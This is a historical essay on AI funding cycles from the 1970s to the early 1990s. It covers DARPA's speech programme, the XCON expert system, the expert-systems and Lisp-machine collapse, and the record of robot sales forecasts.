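In 1980 Michie was still drafting complaints about Lighthill for *Nature* and a House of Lords committee. In 1982 Roger Needham, who had broadly supported Lighthill in 1973, reviewed British AI again with the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer. According to Agar, they recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

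John Kingman, who chaired the SRC's successor, wrote to Lighthill that October. Lighthill replied that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. He blamed earlier difficulties there for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. He suggested that Kingman ask the university's principal, and said the previous principal had shared his view. He also complained of people who wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry.

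Lighthill was defending his own work, and the principals he named as witnesses had needed to settle a quarrel in their university. They could judge whether the department had become easier to run, but that would not show whether British AI had gained. The new review does not show this either, since reviewers can recommend more money for a department because it is good or because it has been short of money.

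Large sums arrived the next year through the Alvey programme, a £350 million collaboration between companies and universities. Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), by a member of the team that evaluated the programme from 1983 to 1990, puts this at about £940 million in 2018 money. Alvey covered advanced information technology in general, including chips and software engineering, so the total cannot be compared with the funding AI had lost. Its AI part was called "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The government started Alvey a decade after the Lighthill report, largely because Japan had announced a programme to build intelligent computers.

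### The Mansfield Amendment

In the 1960s ARPA gave the leading American laboratories money on easy terms. According to Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012), Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford described the proposals of those years as "little more than a handshake". Congress restricted this kind of funding through the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates the amendment to 19 November 1969, when many Americans were worried about the Vietnam War and the military's hold on university science. Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, dates it to 1973. If the earlier date is right, the pressure for military relevance began more than three years before the Lighthill report was published.

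The Defense Department responded by handing several of its basic computer science programmes to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. But Nilsson (2013), in *Understanding Queries and Signals*, writes that until about the mid-1970s DARPA's managers softened the effect by describing computer research in terms of its applications. According to the National Research Council, the flow of DARPA's AI money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", but researchers had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results. The law was only partly responsible for these demands. Lawrence Roberts, who took over the agency's computing office in 1969, also gave AI its own budget line, which made it easier for officials and Congress to question.

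*The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*, from Good Science Project, contrasts George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, with the computing office's early directors. They had wanted to contribute to the country in ways that included the military, while Heilmeier demanded military usefulness in a narrower sense. Skinner describes him more favorably, as a mediator who worked well with the leading AI researchers and fought to keep the field research-oriented. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a director who could name no military uses might have lost the funding altogether.

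### Whether Lighthill influenced American funders

The best evidence that the Lighthill report influenced DARPA is the American Study Group. According to the National Research Council, the report led the Defense Department to set up this panel to assess DARPA's AI programme. The group included some major AI researchers, raised some of the same questions as Lighthill and helped to inform Heilmeier. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, the area Lighthill had criticised most. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where Shakey had been built.

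But the same book records a disagreement about the report's effect. The sociologist James Fleck thought it had considerably sharpened the focus of AI research, while Saul Amarel, an American AI researcher, said that "it didn't affect this country". Haigh doubts that an attack on one controversial British laboratory caused a widespread collapse elsewhere.

American researchers noticed the report. Agar lists a letter of 16 May 1973 to the SRC's chairman from Nils Nilsson and ten others at SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California, and another two weeks later from Charles Rosen of SRI. These letters are evidence of what researchers thought, but the dispute is about funders. DARPA already had a legal reason to avoid projects like Shakey, which had no obvious military use. Lighthill may well have prompted the panel and given officials an argument for something they were inclined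 to do, but none of the evidence shows that DARPA spent less on AI because of him.

### A speech programme that met its target

One well-documented American cut was to the Speech Understanding Research programme, which Roberts started in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. John Pierce, who had also chaired ALPAC, chaired the committee, and Roberts recalled him saying that it would be impossible to make a computer understand human speech. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Allen Newell and J. C. R. Licklider, proposed 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject.

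Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow this with a second five-year project, according to the National Research Council. Five organisations had major groups in the programme, including Bolt Beranek and Newman, a Massachusetts firm. Its progress report, *Speech Understanding Systems* (1976), lists a two-year contract for $1,041,261, about a sixth of the programme's budget for two years.

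The most successful system, Harpy, came from Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon in September 1976. Reddy compares Harpy with the original target in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*.

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Semantic errors | under 10% | 5% |
| Computer instructions per second of speech | about 300 million | about 28 million |
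| Speakers | many | five, after 20 to 30 training sentences each |

A semantic error means the system got the meaning of a sentence wrong. Missing the word "the" did not count as one if the system still understood which documents the speaker wanted.

Harpy used a prebuilt network containing every sentence it would accept, spelled out as speech sounds. It recognised a sentence by finding the path through the network that best matched the recording. An earlier Carnegie Mellon system, Dragon, had followed all the paths at once, which was accurate but slow. Harpy kept only the best path so far and any that matched nearly as well. If the opening sounds fitted "list" and "lift" about equally well, it kept both until later sounds separated them, and it dropped "show" at once. This method, called beam search, limits the combinatorial explosion but occasionally discards the right answer early.

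Reddy called the result one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget. That is fair for Harpy, apart from the small number of speakers. He also credited his team's other system, Hearsay-II, with similar accuracy, but by his own figures it had a 16% semantic error rate on Harpy's grammar, well over the limit.

DARPA nevertheless ended the programme in 1976 without the second project. According to the National Research Council, this was partly because nobody had settled in 1971 exactly how to test the systems, so people could argue about whether Harpy had passed, and some of DARPA's own managers believed the programme had failed. Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives, but that this "wasn't enough to save it" because it had not produced a conspicuously good device to show people.

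Harpy was a long way from such a device. It could only recognise sentences that its builders had allowed for, and Reddy admitted that its network needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies of over 10,000 words, the size Roberts had originally wanted. Reddy expected better ways of storing the network to solve this. A funder who cared about the original goal could reasonably have doubted that they would. But researchers also learned from the decision that meeting an agreed target might not protect their funding.

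DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984, and this time managers and researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. Companies had continued the work in the meantime. Dragon's designer, James Baker, had left for IBM in 1975 with his wife and collaborator, Janet Baker. The Bakers, whose statistical approach came directly from the cancelled programme, later founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 sold a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary.

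### Signs of growth

Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, starting with the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew by roughly 19% a year before the supposed winter and 23% a year during it. The whole society grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the expansion of computing alone does not explain SIGART's growth.

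These figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but weaker evidence about research, since people could join without a grant or an AI job. The group's bulletin later described American AI as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and a scattering of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Membership could have tripled through growth at the smaller sites and among people in other fields while the highly visible sites struggled.

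Haigh also uses Google's counts of words in books, which show that "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common throughout the 1970s. Growth in its use had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age. However, the counts include criticism as well as praise, and book-length critiques by Hubert Dreyfus in 1972 and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in 1976 added to the total.

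Teaching expanded as well. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, so a small circle still decided the subject's content as it spread to new universities. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national association in 1979.

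None of these measures covers funding, for which Nilsson is the most useful source. His history of the field, quoted by Muehlhauser, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He grants that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but says that the promise of applications sustained overall funding from government and industry. Nilsson worked at SRI, which lost robotics funding, so he had little personal reason to remember the period as a good one. However, his dates combine two rather different periods, because excitement about expert systems peaked only in the mid-1980s. The National Research Council's yearly totals for federal AI spending would be a better test than anyone's memory, but they begin in 1984.

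### The case for a winter

Some of the best-known laboratories did suffer losses. Michie's laboratory broke up, SRI lost support for robotics, and DARPA stopped funding speech research. Haigh accepts that any slowdown at DARPA hit the elite laboratories hardest, and thinks this explains the decade's reputation, because their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Nilsson (1984), in *The SRI Artificial Intelligence Center*, wrote of "boom and bust in fashion" over the centre's twenty-five years.

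Memories are also evidence about researchers' confidence, which funding and membership figures measure badly. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found it in "explosive growth". When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. The historian Daniel Crevier, also quoted by Muehlhauser, judged that an intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than at the end of the 1960s. If Hillis remembered correctly, the mood at MIT worsened after 1974 because researchers had trouble extending their programs, not because of a British report or an American law.

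AI's standing among other computer scientists also fell, at least by one measure. After Newell and Simon shared the 1975 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, no AI researcher won it until 1994, when Reddy was one of the two winners. But prizes come many years after the work, and this gap covers the boom of the early 1980s as well as the slumps before and after it.

Britain probably did have a winter in basic AI research, from about 1973 until the Alvey Programme. In the United States, many researchers lost confidence that general intelligence was near, but the evidence points to steady overall funding and growing interest in narrow, useful programs. Anyone using past winters to estimate how often AI booms end badly should therefore count the 1970s as a winter in Britain and at most a partial one in the United States.

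## The expert systems boom and its collapse, 1980 to 1993

In the 1980s the interest in narrow, useful programs grew into an industry. Companies built expert systems with software and specialised computers that start-ups sold, and governments in Japan, the United States and Britain funded large research programmes. By the early 1990s many of the start-ups had shrunk or closed, and the American government had moved much of its funding to other kinds of computing. Few historians doubt that this was an AI winter, even if they doubt that there was one in the 1970s.

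The promises of this boom were much more modest than Herbert Simon's. Muehlhauser concludes that they mainly concerned narrow commercial products, not human-level AI. The main collection of published forecasts has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated trends in computer power. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. The expert systems industry therefore faced an easier test than the one the founders had set. It had to make programs that ordinary companies could use profitably, and it failed to do so.

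### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

An expert system keeps its rules separate from the program that applies them, called the inference engine. The best-known example was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check orders for its VAX computers and plan their assembly. Suppose an order includes a disk drive but no controller, the circuit board that links a drive to the computer. Three simplified rules could deal with it:

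- IF a disk drive has no controller, THEN add a controller to the order.
- IF a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free slot of the right type, THEN put the controller in that slot.
- IF a drive and its controller are in place and nothing connects them, THEN add a cable.

At first only the rule about missing controllers applies. It adds a controller to the list of facts, which makes the slot rule apply, and that in turn leads to the cable. The engine stops when no rule applies. It contains no knowledge of computers, and nobody has to write down the sequence of steps. Mycin, a Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections, mostly worked backward. It started from a possible conclusion, looked for rules that would establish it, and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed.

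XCON's real rules were longer. The system was called R1 as a research project, and *R1* (McDermott, 1980) prints a rule with five conditions that assigns a disk drive to two controllers at once. When several rules applied, the engine preferred the one that matched more of the facts, on the assumption that somebody had written it for a special case.

XCON took about 1,000 steps to configure a typical order, and about three rules could apply at each step. Trying every path would have caused a combinatorial explosion. XCON avoided this because configuring a VAX, unlike most tasks, can nearly always be done by adding one part at a time without undoing a step, as long as the rules are detailed enough to pick the right part.

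### How knowledge engineers built XCON

"Knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, turned their answers into rules and ran the rules on test cases. When the rules produced a mistake, the engineers traced which ones had led to it and asked the specialist what was wrong. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led the work on DENDRAL, maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional.

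DEC let customers choose their own components, so most orders were unique. A typical order had about 90 parts, and roughly a fifth of orders lacked something essential. The company had already failed three times to automate the handling of orders with ordinary programming. *The Formative Years*, John McDermott's 1981 history of the project, describes how he spent a few days at DEC in December 1978 and went back to Carnegie Mellon with two manuals. By April he had a prototype of about 250 rules that handled simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed.

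DEC's specialists then went through the program's output looking for mistakes. Each mistake reminded them of other things they had not thought to mention, and by September the program had about 750 rules. The special cases had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. For two parts of the job, the specialists wrongly swore that they had told McDermott everything. Of the 772 rules in his 1980 paper, 480 were about configuring computers, and the rest did more general work.

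In a formal test on 50 orders, six experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right soon afterwards, but from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. About two fifths of the reports came from wrong or missing rules, and the rest came from bad data, typing errors and misunderstandings by the staff. The 50 test orders had been too small a sample of what customers could ask for. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) write in *Expert Systems* that DEC almost cancelled the project three times because people had expected an instant expert.

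McDermott also thought he had been lucky in his choice of computer. He and DEC had nearly started with the older PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. He believed DEC would probably never have adopted the program if they had. Textbooks later used XCON to show what expert systems could do, but its task was almost ideal in size.

### What XCON saved and what it cost

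By 1986 XCON was configuring over 97% of VAX orders. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that DEC claimed XCON and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook attributes all of it to XCON, while *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a set of course notes from Middlesex University, gives $25 million. The estimates presumably all come from DEC, which also sold computers to builders of expert systems. Even the lowest estimate would have repaid the development cost many times over.

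XCON kept growing. Bobrow and colleagues counted about 3,500 rules in 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work. Over a third of the added rules dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% with extra tasks such as laying out cables. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the total at 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or about twelve every working day.

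Most of this was unavoidable, because DEC kept changing its products. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports a similar rate of change for some of AT&T's telephone equipment. It adds that the knowledge engineers had no control over when they updated the program, because it was little use if it could not order the current products.

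Each change also became harder to make safely. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, or about 31,000 pairs for the prototype's 250 rules and over 19 million for 6,200. Most of those pairs never interacted, because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask. But the engine chose the more specific rule, so adding a rule could stop an existing one from applying. As early as 1980, McDermott's group spent four person-months rewriting the program and cut it to about 500 rules, partly by removing duplication. By December it was back to 850. DEC later developed a new rule language, RIME, mainly to make changes easier.

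By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Haigh takes this number from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, an article by members of the company's own team. Assuming each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, which DEC could easily afford. A smaller manufacturer with an equally varied catalogue would have needed nearly as many rules and people, but with far fewer orders to spread the cost over.

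Most other systems saved much less. According to Russell and Norvig, DuPont had about 100 in use, which saved an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each. That would barely cover the cost of one full-time specialist per system. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections, says only a few expert systems ever reached thousands of rules.

### Why expert systems were brittle

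Expert systems worked well within the area their rules covered but were unreliable at its edge, a weakness engineers called brittleness. One cause was that the rules usually recorded what a specialist does but not why. Mycin linked symptoms to diseases but had no model of how a disease produces symptoms. A doctor with a strange case can think about how the body works, whereas Mycin could only apply the rules that matched. The rules also usually did not specify where they stopped being valid, so the program answered questions outside its area in the same way as any others.

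XCON had failures of this kind too. The early version laid out every computer in a straight line, in a room of unlimited length, so it could not work out exactly how long some cables should be. It also added missing parts to incomplete orders, as its designers had intended. To McDermott's surprise, the factory's staff complained, because they preferred to assemble what they had and ask the customer about the rest.

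More rules could fix each such case once somebody had noticed it, but they could not supply the general knowledge about rooms and customers that a new employee has before any training.

### The public programmes

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 and ran it from 1982 to 1992, at a cost of over ¥50 billion (about $400 million). The plan was to build computers that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. Engineers built machines with hundreds of processors that ran logic programs quickly, but ordinary computers had become so fast by then that few people wanted specialized ones. The project also largely failed to meet its goals for language.

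The project probably had more effect abroad. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in television sets and motorcycles, unless the government invested massively in expert systems. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He was not a neutral adviser, since he co-founded three companies in the field.

DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Its managers had promised Congress direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle. They assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers. Speech recognition went well, but most of the other AI projects disappointed, and DARPA gave up the vehicle at the end of 1987. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in a history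 of the programme quoted by Haigh, write that the agency's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". The agency turned to high-performance numerical computing instead, partly because of the technical failures and partly because of budget cuts under President Reagan.

Britain's £350 million Alvey Programme produced respectable research, but the country's information technology industry did not become noticeably more competitive. This outcome is weak evidence about expert systems because they were only part of the programme.

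The most ambitious project was Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984 to give computers the general knowledge that expert systems lacked. Lenat's earlier programs had made promising discoveries and then stalled, which he blamed on their lack of knowledge. He planned to have people type in an encyclopedia's worth of everyday facts and rules, which would enable the program to learn the rest from books and newspapers. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American companies formed to compete with Japan, funded the project. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and over $500 million from MCC, but these figures seem more likely to describe the whole consortium.

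Lenat had estimated that entering Cyc's knowledge by hand would take about 2,000 person-years. The project has since used roughly that much work and about $200 million. Cyc now has some 30 million rules and facts, but it never began to learn by itself, as he had predicted it would. Haigh suggests that a single consistent body of knowledge may be impossible to write. Cyc is the best evidence that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was right to dismiss a universal encyclopedia for machines, at least one written by hand.

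### The market for Lisp machines

Most AI researchers wrote their programs in the language Lisp, which was slow on ordinary computers. Lisp does not fix in advance what kind of data a variable holds, so a program that adds two values has to check that both are numbers. An ordinary processor needed extra instructions for this check, while the processor in a Lisp machine made it during the addition. Two companies from MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold Lisp machines, as did Texas Instruments. The machines also had large screens, a mouse and excellent programming tools, years before most computers did.

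In the late 1980s a good Lisp machine cost more than $50,000. Companies such as Sun and Apollo sold general workstations for much less. These used processors that Intel and Motorola improved every year for a far larger market. A Symbolics insider recalls in *symbolics lisp machines* that new compilers ran Lisp on these workstations well enough for most purposes, though not quite as well as on Symbolics machines. Symbolics also had to develop most of its own software, while the workstation makers could share a growing stock of Unix programs.

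Texas Instruments' prices show how quickly the cost of running Lisp fell. In 1984 the company introduced a $40,000 Lisp machine. About four years later it offered a $10,000 upgrade that let an Apple Macintosh run Lisp roughly two and a half times as fast as that machine. Not counting the price of the Macintosh, the upgrade delivered about ten times the performance per dollar.

Symbolics was in crisis by 1987. Its collapse became a standard example of the AI winter, but it is weak evidence of whether AI worked, since the same programs could run on a Sun workstation. DEC had already decided it did not need Lisp for daily use. In 1980 XCON took about 15 minutes of computer time per order on a VAX. DEC had the rule engine rewritten in another language, Bliss, and early tests suggested the new version would cut the time to a minute and a half.

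### The 1984 panel

Drew McDermott of Yale (not John McDermott, who designed XCON) chaired the panel that made the phrase "AI winter" known, at the 1984 meeting of the American AI association. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) presents the discussion. Drew McDermott opened with a worst case for five years ahead, which the table compares with later events.

| Scenario for 1989 | What happened |
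|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 and cut new AI spending in 1988, but kept funding speech recognition |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government leaves computing | The project missed its main goals, but ran until 1992, and the government then began another ten-year computing programme |
| Every start-up fails | The market for Lisp machines collapsed, but the four best-known expert system firms lasted into the late 1990s or beyond |
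| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Many companies cut back their AI groups, while DEC and AT&T kept building systems |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became harder to get, but university courses continued and most established staff seem to have stayed |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did, and companies sold rule-based programs as "business logic" |

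The date for the DARPA cut comes from *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, and the fates of the software firms from Senator.

Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the disaster in Drew McDermott's scenario was happening "just as described". The scenario got the direction right in every row of the table, but it was too extreme in all of them except the last. McDermott had said that he did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it", but a milder version did happen. Some people credit him with predicting the AI winter, although he expected it not to happen.

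Roger Schank, also of Yale, came closest to describing the cause. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than anyone could train researchers, so they staffed them with people who had read a book on the subject. He expected the groups to disappoint their companies, whose presidents would then complain to senior Defense Department officials. Haigh, writing later, also describes a shortage of skills but puts more weight on the cost of keeping the systems running.

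John McDermott doubted that disappointment would drive anyone away. He argued that a customer whose system was less capable than he had hoped would still have something useful and would become better informed about AI. That had been roughly his experience at DEC. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than his own, he named several, but did not know how much money they saved or how regularly people used them. His argument assumed that the typical customer would get a helpful program, and this was in doubt.

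Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly predicted a shakeout among the makers of AI computers and expert system software, but he was wrong to expect government funding to hold steady or rise. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State hoped for an "AI dusk" in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. He criticised the belief that a system needed only more of the same, such as 30,000 rules on a faster machine. Strategic Computing was based on much the same belief.

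### Why databases built an industry

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in tables and let users request data without specifying how to find it. Both began as bold academic ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers built impressive prototypes of both, their inventors won Turing Awards, and start-ups with close ties to universities brought both to market. The database companies flourished, Oracle above all, but the market for expert system software collapsed within about ten years.

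Haigh's explanation is that most customers could not develop the skills to use expert systems. Companies that bought a system to save on experts had to hire AI specialists to maintain it, when such specialists were scarce and expensive. Senator adds that most of the cost lay in collecting the knowledge. Firms such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold "shells", inference engines without any rules, but customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge of their trade.

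Expert systems were also harder to fill and maintain than databases. A company that installed a database already had its customers' names and stock lists, and its clerks could type them in. An expert system needed the knowledge of the company's best engineers, which nobody had written down. A clerk could change a customer's address without affecting other records, but a new rule might change the effect of the old ones. Unlike records, rules therefore became harder to add as their number grew.

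One success and one failure cannot establish the cause, and the two cases differ less than they seem to. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their own products, and companies kept using rules to automate routine decisions. Expert systems survived as a feature of other software, so the technique failed less completely than the industry did, although investors in the original start-ups gained little from its survival.

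### Research and use during the slump

Some organisations kept building knowledge-based systems and learned from XCON's troubles. At AT&T, Wright and colleagues built PROSE, which configured telephone equipment. One type of shelf has seven slots, shared between circuit boards that carry signals and boards that monitor them. PROSE stored this as a statement about the product: the number of signal boards is at most seven minus the number of monitoring boards. It could use the same statement to design a shelf or check a customer's design. It also flagged many contradictions when an engineer added new knowledge. Before PROSE, staff prepared orders manually, and an order for one product took seven to fourteen days to reach the factory. With PROSE, they could send a valid order at the push of a button.

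Reports of AI applications in use became less common, however. Senator counts 30 papers at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's conference on such applications in 1989, and 16 in 1993. The conference chose which papers to accept, so these counts are only a rough guide to what companies were doing.

The most important research of the period moved from written rules to probability. Some expert systems had attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that they calculated it from arbitrarily assigned rules. A rule such as "if the grass is wet, it probably rained" cannot take into account later evidence that the sprinkler was on, which should make rain less likely.

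Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks correctly handle evidence that has more than one possible cause. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.2 and the sprinkler 0.3, the two are independent, and the grass is wet whenever either occurs. The probability of wet grass is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. Seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain to 0.2/0.44, or about 0.45. Learning that the sprinkler was on lowers it to 0.2 again, since the sprinkler fully explains the wet grass. Russell and Norvig gave such methods a central place in the first edition of their textbook, in 1995.

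Speech researchers at IBM, under Fred Jelinek, developed a program that estimated from large amounts of text how likely each word was to follow another. This helped it choose between words that sound alike, such as "two" and "too". Electronic text was scarce, and the group's largest supply was about 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written grammar rules in mainstream language research.

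The slump may also have been mainly American and British, as South Korea's growth in those years suggests. Haigh warns that English-language histories treat AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project.

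## Forecasts for factory and household robots

The American robot industry went through its own boom and slump while companies were buying and then abandoning expert systems. Robot forecasts are easier to check than most AI forecasts because many gave a number of robots and a year.

### Shakey and the Unimate

The Stanford Research Institute worked on the robot Shakey from 1966 to 1972, and *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprinted the project's technical reports. Shakey rolled on two motor-driven wheels and carried a television camera and an optical range-finder in a movable head. Whisker-like touch sensors detected collisions. The robot communicated by radio with a large computer, which stored a model of the rooms, doors and boxes.

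A program called STRIPS made the plans by working backwards from the goal, much as SHRDLU did. It had a list of the conditions each action needs and the changes each action makes. To get a box into the next room, for example, it would plan for the robot to roll to the box and then push it through the door. Another program, PLANEX, carried out the plan, monitored each step, and could often resume from a suitable point in the plan if a step went wrong.

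Shakey's team had left out the hardest engineering. The robot had no arm, and in 1966 the researchers decided that existing pattern-recognition methods were good enough for their purposes. To make those methods work, they had to simplify the rooms. The objects were blocks and wedges painted evenly in red, grey or white. The researchers had first used black, but it reflected too little light for the range-finder. The walls were pale, the floor tiles had no visible markings, and regularly spaced fluorescent lights nearly eliminated shadows. Even so, the researchers described their first step towards general vision as "very small indeed".

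The Unimate, the first industrial robot, could not see or plan. It started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot metal parts out of a casting machine. An operator led the arm through the job, and the machine recorded the positions and repeated them. This worked only if each part was in the same place every time. *NBS/RIA Robotics Research Workshop* (Evans, Albus and Barbera, 1978) reports that a robot for welding car bodies cost $60,000 to $65,000, and that the equipment for holding the work in a known position added $20,000 to $25,000. Shakey's builders had also simplified its surroundings, but a car factory could profit from doing so.

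### The automatic factory

In the mid-1970s an international institute for production research, CIRP, ran a Delphi study of manufacturing. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, quotes a summary from 1975. The experts agreed reasonably well on 94 future events, and 24 of these pointed to a fully automatic factory well before 2000. Their median dates were:

- 1980 for software, in wide use, that would automate and optimize every step in making a part
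- 1985 for whole plants under the control of a central computer
- 1990 for more than half of new machine tools to belong to systems that also moved parts between machines

None of this happened on time. Since 2001 the Japanese company Fanuc has run a plant where robots build other robots for weeks with hardly any staff, so automatic factories are possible for some products, but they are still rare in 2026. Baudin points out that the experts also wrongly expected one central computer to run everything, when minicomputers and small programmable controllers were already taking over the work.

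A report for the French government was far more cautious. According to Excell's *This week in 1975*, the report predicted that programmable robots would not improve much before 1978, and that Unimation, the maker of the Unimate, would raise its output from 15–20 robots a month to only 40 or 50. All American makers together sold about 120 a month in 1980, so the production forecast was at least of the right order of magnitude.

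### Robot sales and robot vision

Thirty-one researchers, robot makers and users met in Williamsburg, Virginia, in July 1977 for a National Bureau of Standards workshop. They took part in a Delphi study, which the bureau published in 1978. The table compares their sales forecasts for the United States with approximate actual sales.

| Year | Average forecast | Middle half of the answers | Robots sold |
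|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1,300 | 1,000 to 1,500 | about 1,450 |
| 1985 | 3,300 | 2,200 to 5,000 | about 6,000 |
| 1990 | 12,200 | 5,000 to 20,000 | under 5,000 |

The forecast for 1980 was good, the one for 1985 was too low, and the one for 1990 was much too high. American robot sales did not reach 12,000 a year until about 1997. One participant had objected that past estimates of how fast robots were coming were "far too high" and probably still were. The objection was right about 1990 but not about 1985, when sales were booming and exceeded the forecast.

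The group also expected "complex vision", meaning the ability to recognise shapes, to be on sale by 1983 and on half of all new robots by 1993. The first date was about right, since several companies sold systems that recognised the outlines of parts by the early 1980s, but the second was wrong, because most robots sold in the early 1990s still had no vision. At least a quarter of those who answered had said that complex vision would never reach half of new robots.

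The workshop's own figures suggest that one reason was low demand for complex vision. In most applications, users already knew where each part was to within an inch and would pay only about $7,000 for simple vision. Picking loose parts out of a bin required complex vision, but such jobs were a small share of the total. The participants had therefore predicted when the technology would exist more accurately than how many customers would want it.

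### Hunt and Hunt's forecast for 1990

By the early 1980s magazines were writing about a robot revolution. One forecast was that the United States would have 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, although even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots. In *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, Hunt and Hunt (1983) set out to correct such claims. They estimated that American factories had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982 and collected the following forecasts for 1990 alongside their own.

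| Forecaster | American robots in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Joseph Engelberger, president of Unimation | 150,000 |
| University of Michigan and Society of Manufacturing Engineers (Delphi study) | 150,000 |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 |
| Paul Aron, securities analyst | about 95,000 |
| Robot Institute of America, a trade association | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000 to 100,000 |

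The actual number was roughly 40,000. Hunt and Hunt's forecast came closest, but even the low end of their range was too high. They had expected the number of robots to grow by 30% to 40% a year, and it grew by about 24%. They argued that factories adopt new processes gradually because money, skills and old equipment limit how fast they can change. They were right, but they seem to have underestimated how much these limits would slow adoption. They interviewed robot makers, users and other specialists, so their idea of a cautious forecast may have come from people who were enthusiastic about robots.

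### The contraction of the mid-1980s

American robot sales fell by roughly a third between 1985 and 1987. The industry depended heavily on carmakers, especially General Motors (GM), which had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990. Hunt and Hunt noted that about 64% of these were due after 1985. They thought that the 5,000 robots GM wanted for assembly would require new technology or a reorganised factory floor.

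In 1982 GM and Fanuc formed GMF Robotics, which soon became the largest American robot supplier. When GM's profits fell in 1986, it cancelled a large share of its orders, and GMF had to lay off staff. GM had also struggled to use the robots it already owned. Its new Hamtramck plant in Detroit became notorious for robots that damaged cars and sprayed paint on one another.

A robot's price was only part of the cost of using it. Hunt and Hunt give an estimate of $2.5 million for a welding system with twelve robots, including $850,000 for the robots. The rest paid for welding equipment, conveyors, design, installation and other items. Halving the price of the robots would have cut the total by only 17%, so cheaper robots could not revive the market by themselves.

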